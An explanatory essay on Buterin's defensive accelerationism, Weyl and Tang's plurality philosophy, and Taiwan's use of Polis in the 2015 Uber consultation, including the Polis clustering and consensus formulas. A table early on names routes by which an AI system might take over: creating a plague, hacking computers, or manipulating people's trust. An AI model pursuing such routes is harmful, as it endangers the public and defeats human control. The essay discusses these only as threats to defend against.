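# Plurality, digital democracy tools and defensive accelerationism (d/acc)

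## What d/acc and plurality are, and why they are paired

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a program for steering technology. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster, such as vaccines, secure software and fact-checking tools, and to do so without concentrating power. Plurality is a program of the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, who became the first head of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs in 2022. They want technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. The two programs share a set of tools for public discussion and joint decisions, and supporters of both argue that these tools can help a society govern artificial intelligence (AI) better.

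### Defensive accelerationism

The founding essay of d/acc, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), came out of a debate about how fast technology should advance. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress, and an online movement calling itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers. Buterin agreed with them that delay does harm and that a century of new technology had done far more good than harm, but he disagreed about the direction progress should take. He argued that some technologies undo the damage of others, and that the profit motive alone would not produce them. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it. He also considered AI different from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake the human one.

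Buterin was equally wary of the usual remedy of putting one trusted body in charge. He criticized plans that rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In nine small polls, he asked his social media followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls mostly reflect the views of his followers, who are not a representative sample of the public.

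The "d" could originally stand for four things: defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. A year later, Buterin (2025) reviewed the idea in *d/acc* and joined the four in one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He explained the words by asking what goes wrong without them.

As a form of acceleration, d/acc rejects a general slowdown. Buterin objects to slowing down partly because of the benefits it would forgo and partly because it is unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some areas, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but doubts that it can last.

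In d/acc, "differential" and "defensive" are related ideas. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort). On that view, the order in which technologies arrive matters, so people should speed up those that lower risk and delay those that raise it. Builders who spread technology widely without caring whether it favors attack may avoid a dictatorship, but they leave a world where catastrophe is always possible and where someone can offer protection and then stay in power permanently.

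The "decentralized and democratic" part of d/acc guards against the danger that a central authority meant to protect people can itself create. Buterin's main example is Covid, when the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

The 2023 essay sorts defensive technology into four kinds. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale and one at small scale, and the other two concern information. In 2025 Buterin matched three of the four to ways an AI system might take over the world.

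| Kind of defense | Buterin's examples | AI takeover route it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that survives broken supply chains, satellite internet in wartime | None named |
| Biological | Air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, open-source vaccines | The system creates a plague |
| Cyber | Hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs that reveal no personal data | The system hacks computers |
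| Info | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings | The system persuades people to trust it, or to distrust each other |

Cyber defense and info defense differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nobody disputes that a thief who breaks into a bank account is in the wrong, but people disagree about whether a post about a vaccine is a lie, a mistake or a fair opinion, and no single person or program can settle that for everyone. Buterin concluded that info defense therefore has to be more collective than cyber defense, drawing on the judgment of a large group. Most of the tools that d/acc shares with plurality are for info defense.

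Buterin admits that it is not always possible to classify a technology as defensive. He compares the word to "freedom", which stays useful although people disagree about exactly what it covers. That may be fair for air filters, but it is less reassuring for general-purpose software, which the same person can use to find a security hole and either fix or exploit it.

### Why defense and decentralization go together

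d/acc would be two unrelated wishes, for safety and for spread-out power, if Buterin did not have an argument connecting them. He claims that decentralized, democratic and liberal politics do best where defense is easy. A small community that can protect itself cheaply has no need to submit to a stronger neighbor or to a ruler who promises safety. Where attack is easy, the likelier course is a period of war and then rule by the strongest. His illustrations are mountainous: Switzerland, and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long stayed out of reach of the states in the valleys. The Eurasian steppe, flat and open to cavalry, is his opposite case.

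Buterin picked these examples to fit his argument, and he does not test it against the many countries that fit badly. He raises one awkward case himself, medieval Europe, where castles made defense easy and the result was rule by lords. He answers that he wants defense like that of the Swiss, not that of the lords. This amounts to saying that easy defense helps self-government only when ordinary people control the means of defense, so the two halves of the program are separate requirements.

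A second argument is that groups find it hard to agree on whom to punish and for what, and that attempts to do so without a central authority can turn into mob justice. Protective technology leaves them with less to fight over. Better tools for telling truth from falsehood mean fewer fights about censorship, and quick vaccines mean less pressure on people who spread disease. In this argument, info defense partly replaces rules, whereas much of the enthusiasm for the same tools in AI policy comes from the hope that they will help people write rules.

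Buterin does not think defense alone is enough for AI. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before the defenses were ready. In 2025 he responded by considering two stopgaps: legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause computing hardware worldwide. He has remained just as wary of relying on trusted parties. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticized a plan that the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which the safety-minded companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because both assume that one's own side is the good one. He claimed only "medium confidence" in his position. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards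 Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines public access to AI models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

### Plurality and its authors

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) adopted the word "Plurality" for the direction he wanted technology to take. He uses "pluralism" to mean a social philosophy that values many different social and cultural groups and tries to help them flourish and cooperate. Weyl and Tang developed the program in their 2024 book *Plurality*, which combines a theory of society with Tang's experience in the Taiwanese government.

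The three knew each other's work well before anyone paired the programs, and Buterin was already a collaborator when he judged that the two programs fit together. Weyl and Tang served together on the board of RadicalxChange, which grew out of Weyl's earlier ideas about markets and voting, and Weyl credits Tang with shaping his views. In *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization*, Buterin and Weyl wrote about elites' monopolization of technology and the populist anger it had provoked. With the economist Zoë Hitzig, they also invented quadratic funding, a matching rule that favors projects with many small donors. Buterin (2024) described the book at length and favorably in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*. He had contributed a passage to the book, and he thanked Weyl and Tang for discussing the essay with him.

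### Surviving and thriving

In 2023 Buterin connected d/acc to plurality rather loosely, telling followers of Weyl that d/acc could "easily include" their interest in better democratic coordination. He conceded that he could fairly be accused of "shoehorning" some social tools into a scheme about defense, since some of them help well-meaning people agree with one another rather than protect them from attackers. One of these tools was Polis, open-source software in which participants vote on short statements. It groups participants by their votes and shows what the groups agree on. Buterin suggested the label "democracy acceleration" for such tools and thought they might help democratize the institutions that work on AI.

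Buterin's 2025 essay tries to strengthen the link between d/acc and plurality. He added an axis to his chart of defensive technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that in every field the knowledge needed for one is close to the knowledge needed for the other. He suggested that research into how viruses persist in the body, done to explain Long Covid, might also help against Alzheimer's disease and even aging. Solar panels and batteries support growth and also supply power when a grid fails. Among social tools, he named Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to misleading posts, for highly adversarial settings and Polis for reasonably cooperative ones. He wrote that very similar ideas motivate both. He considered prediction markets, where people bet on future events, useful in either setting.

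Polis and Community Notes have similar designs, since both look for agreement between people who usually disagree. But success in one setting may not carry over to the other. Most people who join a Polis conversation want to take part in it, whereas some who rate notes on X want their side to win. A friendly consultation also becomes worth manipulating once a government promises to act on the result, and a tool built for friendly conditions then has to withstand hostile ones. The chart is best read as a hypothesis that the same engineering can work in both settings.

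### Deliberation, mini-publics and bridging

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence before they state a judgment. For example, the residents of an apartment building might have to decide whether to replace the boiler. A questionnaire would collect their first impressions. They deliberate if they instead meet, hear an engineer's estimate, listen to a retired neighbor explain how a sudden bill would affect her budget, and consider paying in installments before they vote. They may still disagree, but they will better understand what they disagree about.

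A mini-public is a group chosen by lottery to resemble a population and deliberate on its behalf. Suppose a school with 900 families wants advice on changing its hours. An open meeting would mostly draw parents with strong feelings and free evenings. The school could instead choose 30 families by lot, check that their mix of grades and neighborhoods roughly matches the whole school's, and give them two Saturdays to go over the timetable and talk with the bus company. Their advice would be an estimate of what all 900 families might think if they had the same time and information. The other 870 families would not have had either, so they may not accept the advice.

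Bridging means ranking statements or content by support from people who usually disagree, rather than by total support. Suppose ten colleagues, seven meat-eaters and three vegetarians, are choosing a restaurant. All the meat-eaters and none of the vegetarians approve of the steakhouse, while four meat-eaters and two vegetarians approve of the noodle bar. The steakhouse wins on total support, seven votes to six. If each restaurant is instead scored by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the noodle bar wins, 57 percent to zero. Working systems use more elaborate formulas, but they follow the same principle and have the same limitation. Because a bridging score measures agreement, a true statement that one camp hates can rank below a bland one.

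Bridging does not require deliberation, since a person can rate a note in a few seconds without seeing a counterargument. A mini-public can deliberate for a month without software.

### Three claims about governing AI

Supporters who say these tools help govern AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that the tools help societies make rules about AI harms, such as fraud with faked voices and faces. Good evidence would be a proposal that came from the participants, was missing from the government's earlier draft and then appeared in the law. A later fall in the harm that other causes do not explain would be even better evidence. Large turnouts and satisfied participants prove little, because officials can consult the public about a decision they have already made. The existence of a sensible law does not prove the claim either. Buterin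 cites Taiwan's liability for false advertising as a rule that encourages info defense, but in that example he does not say whether public deliberation produced the rule.

Another claim is that the tools protect shared information from manipulation, including by AI. Researchers can test this by comparing similar posts with and without a correction to see whether people shared or believed the corrected ones less. They also need to know what portion of misleading posts get a correction and how soon, since a note protects few readers if most have already seen the post. Info defense is meant for attacks in which an organized group, or one person running many AI-written accounts, tries to push its own notes through. Researchers therefore need results from such attacks, because results from quiet periods don't show whether the tools can withstand them.

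The last claim is that the tools put public values into AI models. To support it, the evidence must show that the people consulted resemble the public they speak for, that their answers changed the written principles or the training data, that the resulting model behaves differently from an otherwise identical one trained on the company's own choices, and that the difference remains in the product people use. A company that only holds a consultation and publishes a report has completed at most the first of these steps.

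## The plurality philosophy

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang start from a conflict between digital technology and democracy. They believe that technology has encouraged surveillance and division, that democratic governments have responded with restrictive rules while investing too little themselves, and that neither was inevitable. As a remedy, they propose designs for identity, voting and public discussion based on a theory of how individuals and groups make up a society.

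### Three visions of the future

In "A Widening Gulf," from *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang divide the threats from technology into two kinds. "Centralizing" threats give a few people power over everyone else, as when a government uses face recognition to identify protesters. "Anti-social" threats weaken the ties between people, as when social media deepen political hostility or financial speculation escapes the law. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe free societies as living in a narrow corridor between authoritarian rule and social collapse, and Weyl and Tang argue that technology is now squeezing that corridor from both sides.

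Weyl and Tang connect each kind of threat to an ideology, and take the names from the computer game Civilization VI, where players choose between Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. RadicalxChange's earlier essay *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century* used the same scheme. Technocrats expect AI to make goods cheap and plentiful. They would share the wealth through a universal basic income and keep dangerous systems under tight central control. Weyl and Tang put Sam Altman of OpenAI in this group, along with China's official AI plan. Libertarians expect cryptography and markets to replace politics. Here Weyl and Tang cite the Bitcoin community and the investor Peter Thiel, among others. Digital Democracy, Weyl and Tang's own vision, is of digital tools that let very large numbers of people take part in decisions.

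In Buterin's simplified version of the argument, technocracy risks centralization, libertarianism risks conflict, and older forms of democracy risk stagnating and losing ground to both. Weyl and Tang also describe existing democracies as rigid and paralyzed, and they point out that most citizens still vote once every few years under rules that have barely changed in a century. But they blame the economic stagnation of the last fifty years largely on the other two ideologies. US productivity grew about twice as fast in the middle of the twentieth century as it did before or has since. They attribute the slowdown to technology that replaces workers, which they associate with technocracy, and to free-market policies, which they associate with libertarianism.

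This is the weakest part of the book. Economists suspect many causes of the slowdown, and Weyl and Tang mention some of them, including that new inventions may be getting harder to find. They also admit that the evidence only imperfectly supports some of the criticisms of technology they accept. On polarization, they cite a study by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which found that it had not grown faster among the groups of Americans that use the internet more. Weyl and Tang are more persuasive on the history of computing. The personal computer, the internet and the smartphone mostly helped people create and communicate, and their inventors were not trying to replace human workers or escape from government. Technology has therefore taken a third direction before, whether or not one accepts the politics that Weyl and Tang attach to it.

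### People as intersections of groups

According to the *Plurality* chapter *What is ⿻?*, technocrats and libertarians make the same mistake, which Weyl and Tang call "monist atomism". Both imagine a society as separate individuals plus one whole that contains them all, leaving out the groups in between. They disagree only about how much authority the whole should have.

The alternative comes from the early twentieth-century German sociologist Georg Simmel, whose theory *Plurality* explains in its chapter *Connected Society*. In an isolated village, a woman may work, worship and celebrate with the same few families, and they define most of who she is. If she moves to a city, she may work with one group, worship with another and play football with a third. Few people, if any, will share her exact combination, so she becomes more distinct as she joins more groups. She may also feel lonelier,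 because each group knows only a part of her.

The groups have to cross one another for this to happen. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* contrasts crossing groups with nested ones, such as a nation, a social class and a subdivision of that class. Knowing all three does not single a person out, but knowing her employer, clubs and scientific societies very nearly does. Weyl and Tang conclude that individuality grows out of group life, and that a state that treats people only as separate citizens misses much of what makes them individuals.

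They see this mistake in three basic institutions: private property, state identity documents and one-person-one-vote. They grant that governments had good reasons to adopt these institutions. A pension office, for example, could hardly have worked without one simple list of who was entitled to what. But such a list doesn't record how people are connected, and Weyl and Tang want institutions to count the connections as well as the individuals. Some of the voting rules they favor therefore give less weight to votes from people who usually vote alike. They also follow the American philosopher John Dewey in arguing that the public affected by a problem should govern it. The towns along a polluted river may form such a public even if a national border runs between them.

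Libertarians also value a variety of groups, but they rely mainly on people's freedom to leave one group and start another. Buterin illustrates the difference with an example from Taiwan, where volunteers built their own versions of government websites at addresses that replaced the letter "o" with a zero. When a version became popular, ministries merged its code into the official site, so the volunteers' temporary exit from the official system benefited everyone who had stayed in it.

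### Identity from many partial vouchers

The theory is easiest to see in the design of digital identity. Online votes and benefits require a way to establish who is taking part. In the *Plurality* chapter *Identity and Personhood*, Weyl and Tang criticize systems that tie everything to a single biometric record.

India's Aadhaar is the most prominent example. Mavroudis (2025), in *What if we could hot swap our Biometrics?*, puts its enrollment at 1.4 billion people and classes it as a general-purpose identity, unlike a single-purpose health service number. Enrollment agents took a photograph, two iris scans and ten fingerprints from each resident, and the authority checked that the person had not enrolled before. Someone who later claims a benefit can give a fingerprint, which the central system confirms or rejects. Weyl and Tang credit Aadhaar with reaching more than 99 percent of the population,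 including marginalized communities. However, the same design could let administrators track a person's activities across many parts of life.

Worldcoin, a private project that Altman helped launch, avoids this by using an iris scan only to open an account, but people can then steal or sell the accounts. Any system that relies on irises alone would also fail everywhere at once if someone learned to forge them.

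Weyl and Tang would instead rely on what other people already know about a person. Suppose a woman has to prove she is over 18. Her old friends, her school and her doctor could each confirm it without having spied on her, and none of them has a full record of her life. A wine shop might accept one confirmation, while a bank might ask for four. If she lost the key to her account, any three of five friends or institutions she had chosen earlier could restore her access.

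Her risk depends on how the five guardians are connected. If each has a 10 percent chance of turning dishonest and they act independently, the chance that at least three turn dishonest is under 1 percent. If all five work in the same office and would act together, her risk returns to 10 percent, the same as with a single guardian. Weyl and Tang therefore suggest drawing the guardians from separate parts of her life, so that they are unlikely to conspire.

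Independent evidence of a person's age is harder to find. Her school and her doctor may both have copied her date of birth from the same birth certificate, in which case their two statements amount to one piece of evidence.

Another difficulty is verifying strangers, who may have no institution in common. Weyl and Tang imagine a world of 10 billion people in which each person belongs to 100 institutions that can vouch for them. They calculate that if memberships were random, two strangers would almost always share at least five institutions as long as no more than about 300 existed. They hope for far more, perhaps 100,000, but with random memberships, about nine in ten pairs of strangers would then share none. They answer that people who meet are rarely random strangers, and that institutions could also vouch for one another. This may work, but a shop would then be trusting a customer's church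 only because the shop's bank trusts it. They also concede that getting so many systems to work together would be a "herculean" task, and that friends may not want facts they learned in private used as evidence.

Vouchers do not show whether the woman has a second account, either. Buterin notes that if she chooses her recovery guardians badly, the harm falls mostly on her, whereas a basic income or a vote seems to need a whole community to agree on who its members are. Someone with twenty sets of friends willing to vouch for separate accounts might collect twenty incomes. Aadhaar and Worldcoin use biometrics to check for duplicates directly, an advantage the voucher system has yet to match.

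### From *Radical Markets* to Civic AI

Weyl came to this view of society gradually. In their earlier book *Radical Markets*, he and the legal scholar Eric Posner applied economic theory to property and voting. One proposal would require owners to name a price for their property, pay tax on that price and sell to anyone who offers it. Buterin recalls that Weyl's focus then shifted, much as his own did, from individuals to the connections between them. Buterin's reason was that many clever economic designs work perfectly when people act separately but fail when they collude.

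*Why I Am a Pluralist* gave Weyl's new outlook a name in 2022. By their 2024 book, he and Tang wanted to extend the property tax so that several people or groups could each own part of the same asset. They still saw a role for markets, which they consider safer than a world government for coordinating people who have little in common. They also tried to produce the book in a way that fit its argument, by taking contributions from volunteers, placing the text in the public domain and forgoing royalties.

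Tang has since applied the philosophy to AI with Caroline Green, the director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They call their approach Civic AI, and the institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents its six principles. These combine plurality with the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes care as a process that starts with noticing a need and includes learning from its recipients how well it worked. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns controlling a single system, but Tang and Green are more interested in how many people and many AI systems can live together. The institute offers their principles as an addition to technical safeguards, which it still considers indispensable.

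The requirements below draw on the Institute's statement and on a speech that Tang gave at Oxford in March 2026.

| Principle | What it would require of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Its builders find out whom existing institutions overlook, and the system helps those people to be heard |
| Responsibility | Someone answers for the system when it fails |
| Competence | People can check how it works, and its failures stay small |
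| Responsiveness | Those it harms can contest a result and force a repair |
| Solidarity | It follows open standards, works with other systems and lets users leave |
| Symbiosis | It can hand over its work or shut down, and it does not try to grow without limit |

Tang suggests that communities begin with one public service, such as school enrollment. Suppose a school district uses an AI assistant to assign places. The assistant satisfies part of solidarity if the district can move its records to a rival product, and part of symbiosis if staff can switch it off and do the work themselves. An engineer could check both fairly quickly. Attentiveness is much harder to check, because the data leave out parents who never applied, some of whom may have been unable to read the form. Tang calls the six principles a minimum standard and considers a system that fails any of them unready to serve a democratic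 community. But neither the speech nor the Institute's statement defines what counts as passing, so for now the principles are more useful as questions for buyers than as a test.

Tang and the Institute want AI systems to be local. Their model is the kami, a spirit in Japan's Shinto religion that belongs to a particular place, so the kami of a river does not manage the forest. Similarly, a school, a clinic and a trade union would each have its own assistant, which people could inspect, contest and replace. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, keep one on a small computer that needs no internet connection. When Tang told it during a flight to write about democracy, it produced a text about listening. That text mostly reflects the pair's own writings, which they had supplied to the assistant, but their setup shows that people can run such an assistant on hardware they control.

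Tang concedes that many small systems would be less efficient than one large one, but compares them to a mixed garden that survives when a single crop would fail. The comparison works only if the systems really differ. If a thousand schools and clinics build their assistants on the same model, they may all share its faults. A company that accepts no local limits could also draw users away from communities that do, and the six principles include no way to prevent this.

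### Two complaints from a sympathetic reader

Buterin admires the philosophy, but one of his two complaints is that "the Plurality vibe" combines claims that people could accept or reject separately. Someone can believe that healthy connections between people matter without believing that voting rules should take account of how connected the voters are. Someone might also want such rules for the United Nations and still think that a great work should be one author's vision. Buterin partly excuses the book because many people wrote it. He adds that nineteenth-century liberalism also combined democracy with markets, although plenty of people like only one of the two.

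Weyl and Tang define plurality in three parts. The descriptive part, which they trace to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, is that overlapping groups make up the social world. The normative part, from the political theorist Danielle Allen, is that diversity fuels progress if a society handles it well and conflict if it does not. The prescriptive part, which they associate with Tang, is that digital technology should help societies handle diversity well. Tang's title as digital minister used the Mandarin word *shuwei*, which can mean both "digital" and "plural".

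A reader can accept one step of this argument and reject the next. A libertarian could agree with Simmel about groups and conclude that governments should leave groups alone. Buterin raises a similar puzzle about the value of actors who differ from the dominant ones. People might welcome billionaires as an exception to governments that all behave alike, or active governments as an exception to billionaires who all behave alike. He expects people to answer according to how they already felt about each group, and he recommends plurality as a complement to other political views rather than a replacement.

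He also complains that the book has no real notion of better and worse ideas, only of gaining more by combining more diverse ones. Arendt's work suggests one reply. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Plurality Forum* describes her view of politics as a discussion among people with different opinions, not a search for a single truth. That is a fair answer when a town is deciding how much risk to accept from a chemical plant, but not when it needs to know whether the plant is leaking.

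Dewey offers a stronger reply. He thought that new technologies make people depend on one another in ways they cannot easily see, so experts have to notice the dependence and explain it. Weyl and Tang call such people "mirrors" and include the founders of trade unions and rural electricity cooperatives. Once the public understands the problem, it takes over the decisions and the mirror's role fades. Expertise therefore has a place in the philosophy, but Weyl and Tang do not explain how the public should tell a good mirror from a crank, who will also claim to have noticed a hidden danger. Buterin suggests adding prediction markets and giving each person a subsidy to bet with, so that the wealthy do not dominate. Such markets can reward good forecasters, but only on questions that events eventually settle, and a town may have to decide about its chemical plant before then.

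## Polis, vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

Weyl and Tang draw much of their evidence from Taiwan, where supporters of plurality most often cite a 2015 dispute over Uber. Volunteers used Polis to let taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and anyone else with an interest vote on one another's opinions, and took the points on which the opposing camps agreed to the transport ministry. They tried to turn that agreement into rules through vTaiwan, a longer process that had grown out of a protest the year before.

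### From an occupied legislature to vTaiwan

In March 2014 students and other protesters occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop a trade agreement with China, which they thought the ruling party was rushing through. The occupation, which became known as the Sunflower Movement, lasted about three weeks. Tang helped stream it live and organize its discussions. In an interview on the website of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), Tang recalls that some 20 civic organizations had agreed on a coherent set of demands by the end, a rare result for an occupation. The protesters were also objecting to a style of government that Moats and Tseng call "paternalistic" in *Sorting a Public?*.

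Some of the programmers who supported the protest belonged to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteers. According to the online magazine Shareable, g0v began in 2012, when citizens who found the government's economic reform plans opaque built shadow websites to explain them. One of its sites turned the national budget into charts and let visitors discuss any item. Buterin calls this approach "fork and merge". In software, programmers fork a project when they copy its code and develop the copy separately, and merge when they bring the changes back into the original. The volunteers could fork a government site without permission, but they always needed an official's agreement to merge their changes.

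g0v used vTaiwan to extend this way of working from websites to laws. In December 2014, Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, came to a g0v hackathon. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, she wanted volunteers to build a site where people across the country could debate policy calmly and rationally. The volunteers would run the process, and the government would either act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not. Their first case, in early 2015, was about company law.

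A case passes through four stages, which g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists as proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Volunteers and officials first define the issue, collect the facts and look for the people it affects. Anyone may then comment online. In the reflection stage, officials, experts and affected groups hold a live-streamed, face-to-face meeting. Finally, the responsible ministry drafts a law, a regulation or a guideline. The British innovation foundation Nesta stresses the openness of the process, in which volunteers summarized, transcribed and published the entire consultation as it happened.

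Uber began operating in Taiwan without asking permission, but taxi drivers did not mind at first because its original service cost more than a taxi. According to Tang, drivers for its later service, UberX, could charge less than taxis because they had no professional license, carried no passenger insurance and paid no tax. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded a ban. Until then, vTaiwan had relied on bringing all the domestic stakeholders into a working group, so that neither the press nor parliament could deny that a consensus existed. Tang concluded that this did not work for Uber, so the volunteers used Polis to hear from a much larger and less organized group.

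### How Polis works

A small team began developing Polis in 2012. According to Participedia, they were responding to the difficulty of communicating on a large scale during Iran's protests of 2009 and 2010 and the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. They made the code open source in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government. The developers' paper, *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), is the fullest account of the method.

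An organizer writes a question and usually adds some opening statements, called seeds. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Because Polis has no reply button, someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one, but cannot start an argument beneath it or take the discussion off topic. Participants also cannot ask an author what a statement means or answer an argument directly. Polis alone is therefore closer to an unusually open survey than to deliberation, and vTaiwan relied on its later meeting for people to exchange reasons.

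The software records the votes in a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If six people agree with a statement, two disagree and two pass, the average is 0.4, and the software assigns 0.4 to everyone who has not voted on it for the next calculation. It excludes participants with fewer than seven votes, who would otherwise bunch up in the middle of the map.

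That map comes from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. In a conversation with 98 statements, each participant is a point in a 98-dimensional space. The method finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and plots everyone on those two axes. People who vote alike land near one another. The software also moves people who cast few votes outward, to compensate for the averages that stand in for their missing votes. It multiplies their distance from the center by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far from the center as they would otherwise be.

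Next the software looks for groups on the map using k-means clustering. It places a few centers, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members and repeats until little changes. It tries this with two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups. To stop the display from flickering, it adopts a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row. It never analyzes the wording of the statements, which is why it worked in Chinese without changes.

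With the groups in place, Polis can pick out the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else, and those that all groups tend to support. For the latter it uses group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". For each group, take the number of members who agreed with the statement (A) and the number who voted on it at all, including those who passed (N), and estimate the group's agreement as (A + 1)/(N + 2). The score is the product of these estimates, with one factor for each group:

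Score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one half when a group has cast few votes. The estimate is one half for a group with no votes, and two thirds instead of 100 percent for a group with only one vote, in favor.

Consider a conversation in which 80 people belong to one group and 20 to the other, and everyone votes on both of these statements.

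| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 78 | 2 | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X is more popular, but Y scores much higher. The score is roughly the chance that one person picked at random from each group would both agree, so nearly unanimous support in the large group cannot make up for rejection in the small one. Group size hardly matters, so the 20 people can block a statement as effectively as the 80. Each additional group multiplies the score by another number below one, so a score of 0.47 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other statements in the same conversation.

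### Four weeks of voting on Uber

Public voting began on July 15, 2015, and ran for about a month. The question was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. The instructions, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants to begin each statement with "I feel", to write down one feeling at a time and not to ask questions. They also explained that the system was meant to find a variety of groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads. Before voting began, a moderator had entered statements people could use to identify themselves, such as "I am a Taxi driver", along with sample opinions on tax, insurance and peak-hour prices.

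Accounts of the turnout differ by a factor of more than two. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, while Small and colleagues say close to 2,000. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000, g0v more than 4,000 and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung more than 4,500. The highest figures probably include people who opened the page but never voted. Moats and Tseng report 47,539 votes, about 27 for each of their participants. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 10.57 votes per participant for the same conversation, which is almost exactly 47,539 votes divided by 4,500 people. Small and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants.

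Moderators also cut the statements from nearly 200 to 98, removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Moats and Tseng went through the conversation day by day and found that this took a good deal of judgment. On the second day, for example, several participants wrote long complaints that the government was failing to enforce its existing order for Uber to stop, and the moderator deleted four of them. A shorter statement, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote as a replacement, said that the government should simply suspend Uber and that citizens had no need to express an opinion. It drew more disagreement than any other statement in the conversation.

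The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day on. Small and colleagues describe the last two groups as supporters and opponents of Uber. The opponents worried about public safety, unfair competition with taxis and lax enforcement. The supporters praised Uber's service, thought its drivers were safer and believed it was already regulated well enough.

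Both groups nevertheless backed several statements. They wanted UberX drivers to carry liability insurance for their passengers, Uber to resolve its tax problem in Taiwan, and all transport services to collect ratings from passengers. They also wanted the government to set fair rules for the whole industry without protecting any vested interest. One popular statement was that the government should face the challenge from Uber while improving taxi supervision, so that taxi drivers and their passengers could enjoy service of the same quality.

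Wording made a large difference. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi service could improve. A pollster with a fixed list of questions might have asked only about manners and reported a deadlock. Small and colleagues make this point in favor of their own software, but the votes support it. Participants wrote many of the statements themselves, and some of their wordings won agreement where others had not.

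The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a livestreamed public meeting on August 27, 2015. The transport ministry later revised several clauses of the relevant rules, according to Moats and Tseng. Tang says that Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut the meter, and that taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more when demand is high. In rural areas, people who care for the elderly can form cooperatives under the same rules and use an app to offer rides for extra income. Tang credits these changes to a "Multi-Purpose Taxi Act" and says that passengers and drivers, including Uber's own, set the norms.

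This account may give the consultation too much credit. Between the meeting and Uber's conversion into a taxi fleet, the government sharply raised the fines for unlicensed passenger services, and Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017. The threat of fines may explain Uber's compliance better than the consensus does. The ministry might also have demanded insurance, tax and registration without the consultation, since these were obvious requirements. The Uber case is good evidence that Polis can find an agenda acceptable to two hostile camps, but weaker evidence that the public's statements changed the law, because showing that would require comparing the law with what the ministry had planned beforehand.

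### Missing votes

Since 2021, independent researchers have examined Polis more closely, and much of their criticism concerns missing votes. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) analyzed 18 Polis data sets and found that participants had seen an average of 18.2 percent of the statements. In many of the data sets, up to a third of participants had responded to only one statement, often their own. For *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff collected 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each, from national consultations to Anthropic's search for principles to guide an AI model. The typical participant voted on 93 percent of the available statements where moderators kept the list short, but only 15 percent where the list kept growing. People spent about the same time voting in both cases.

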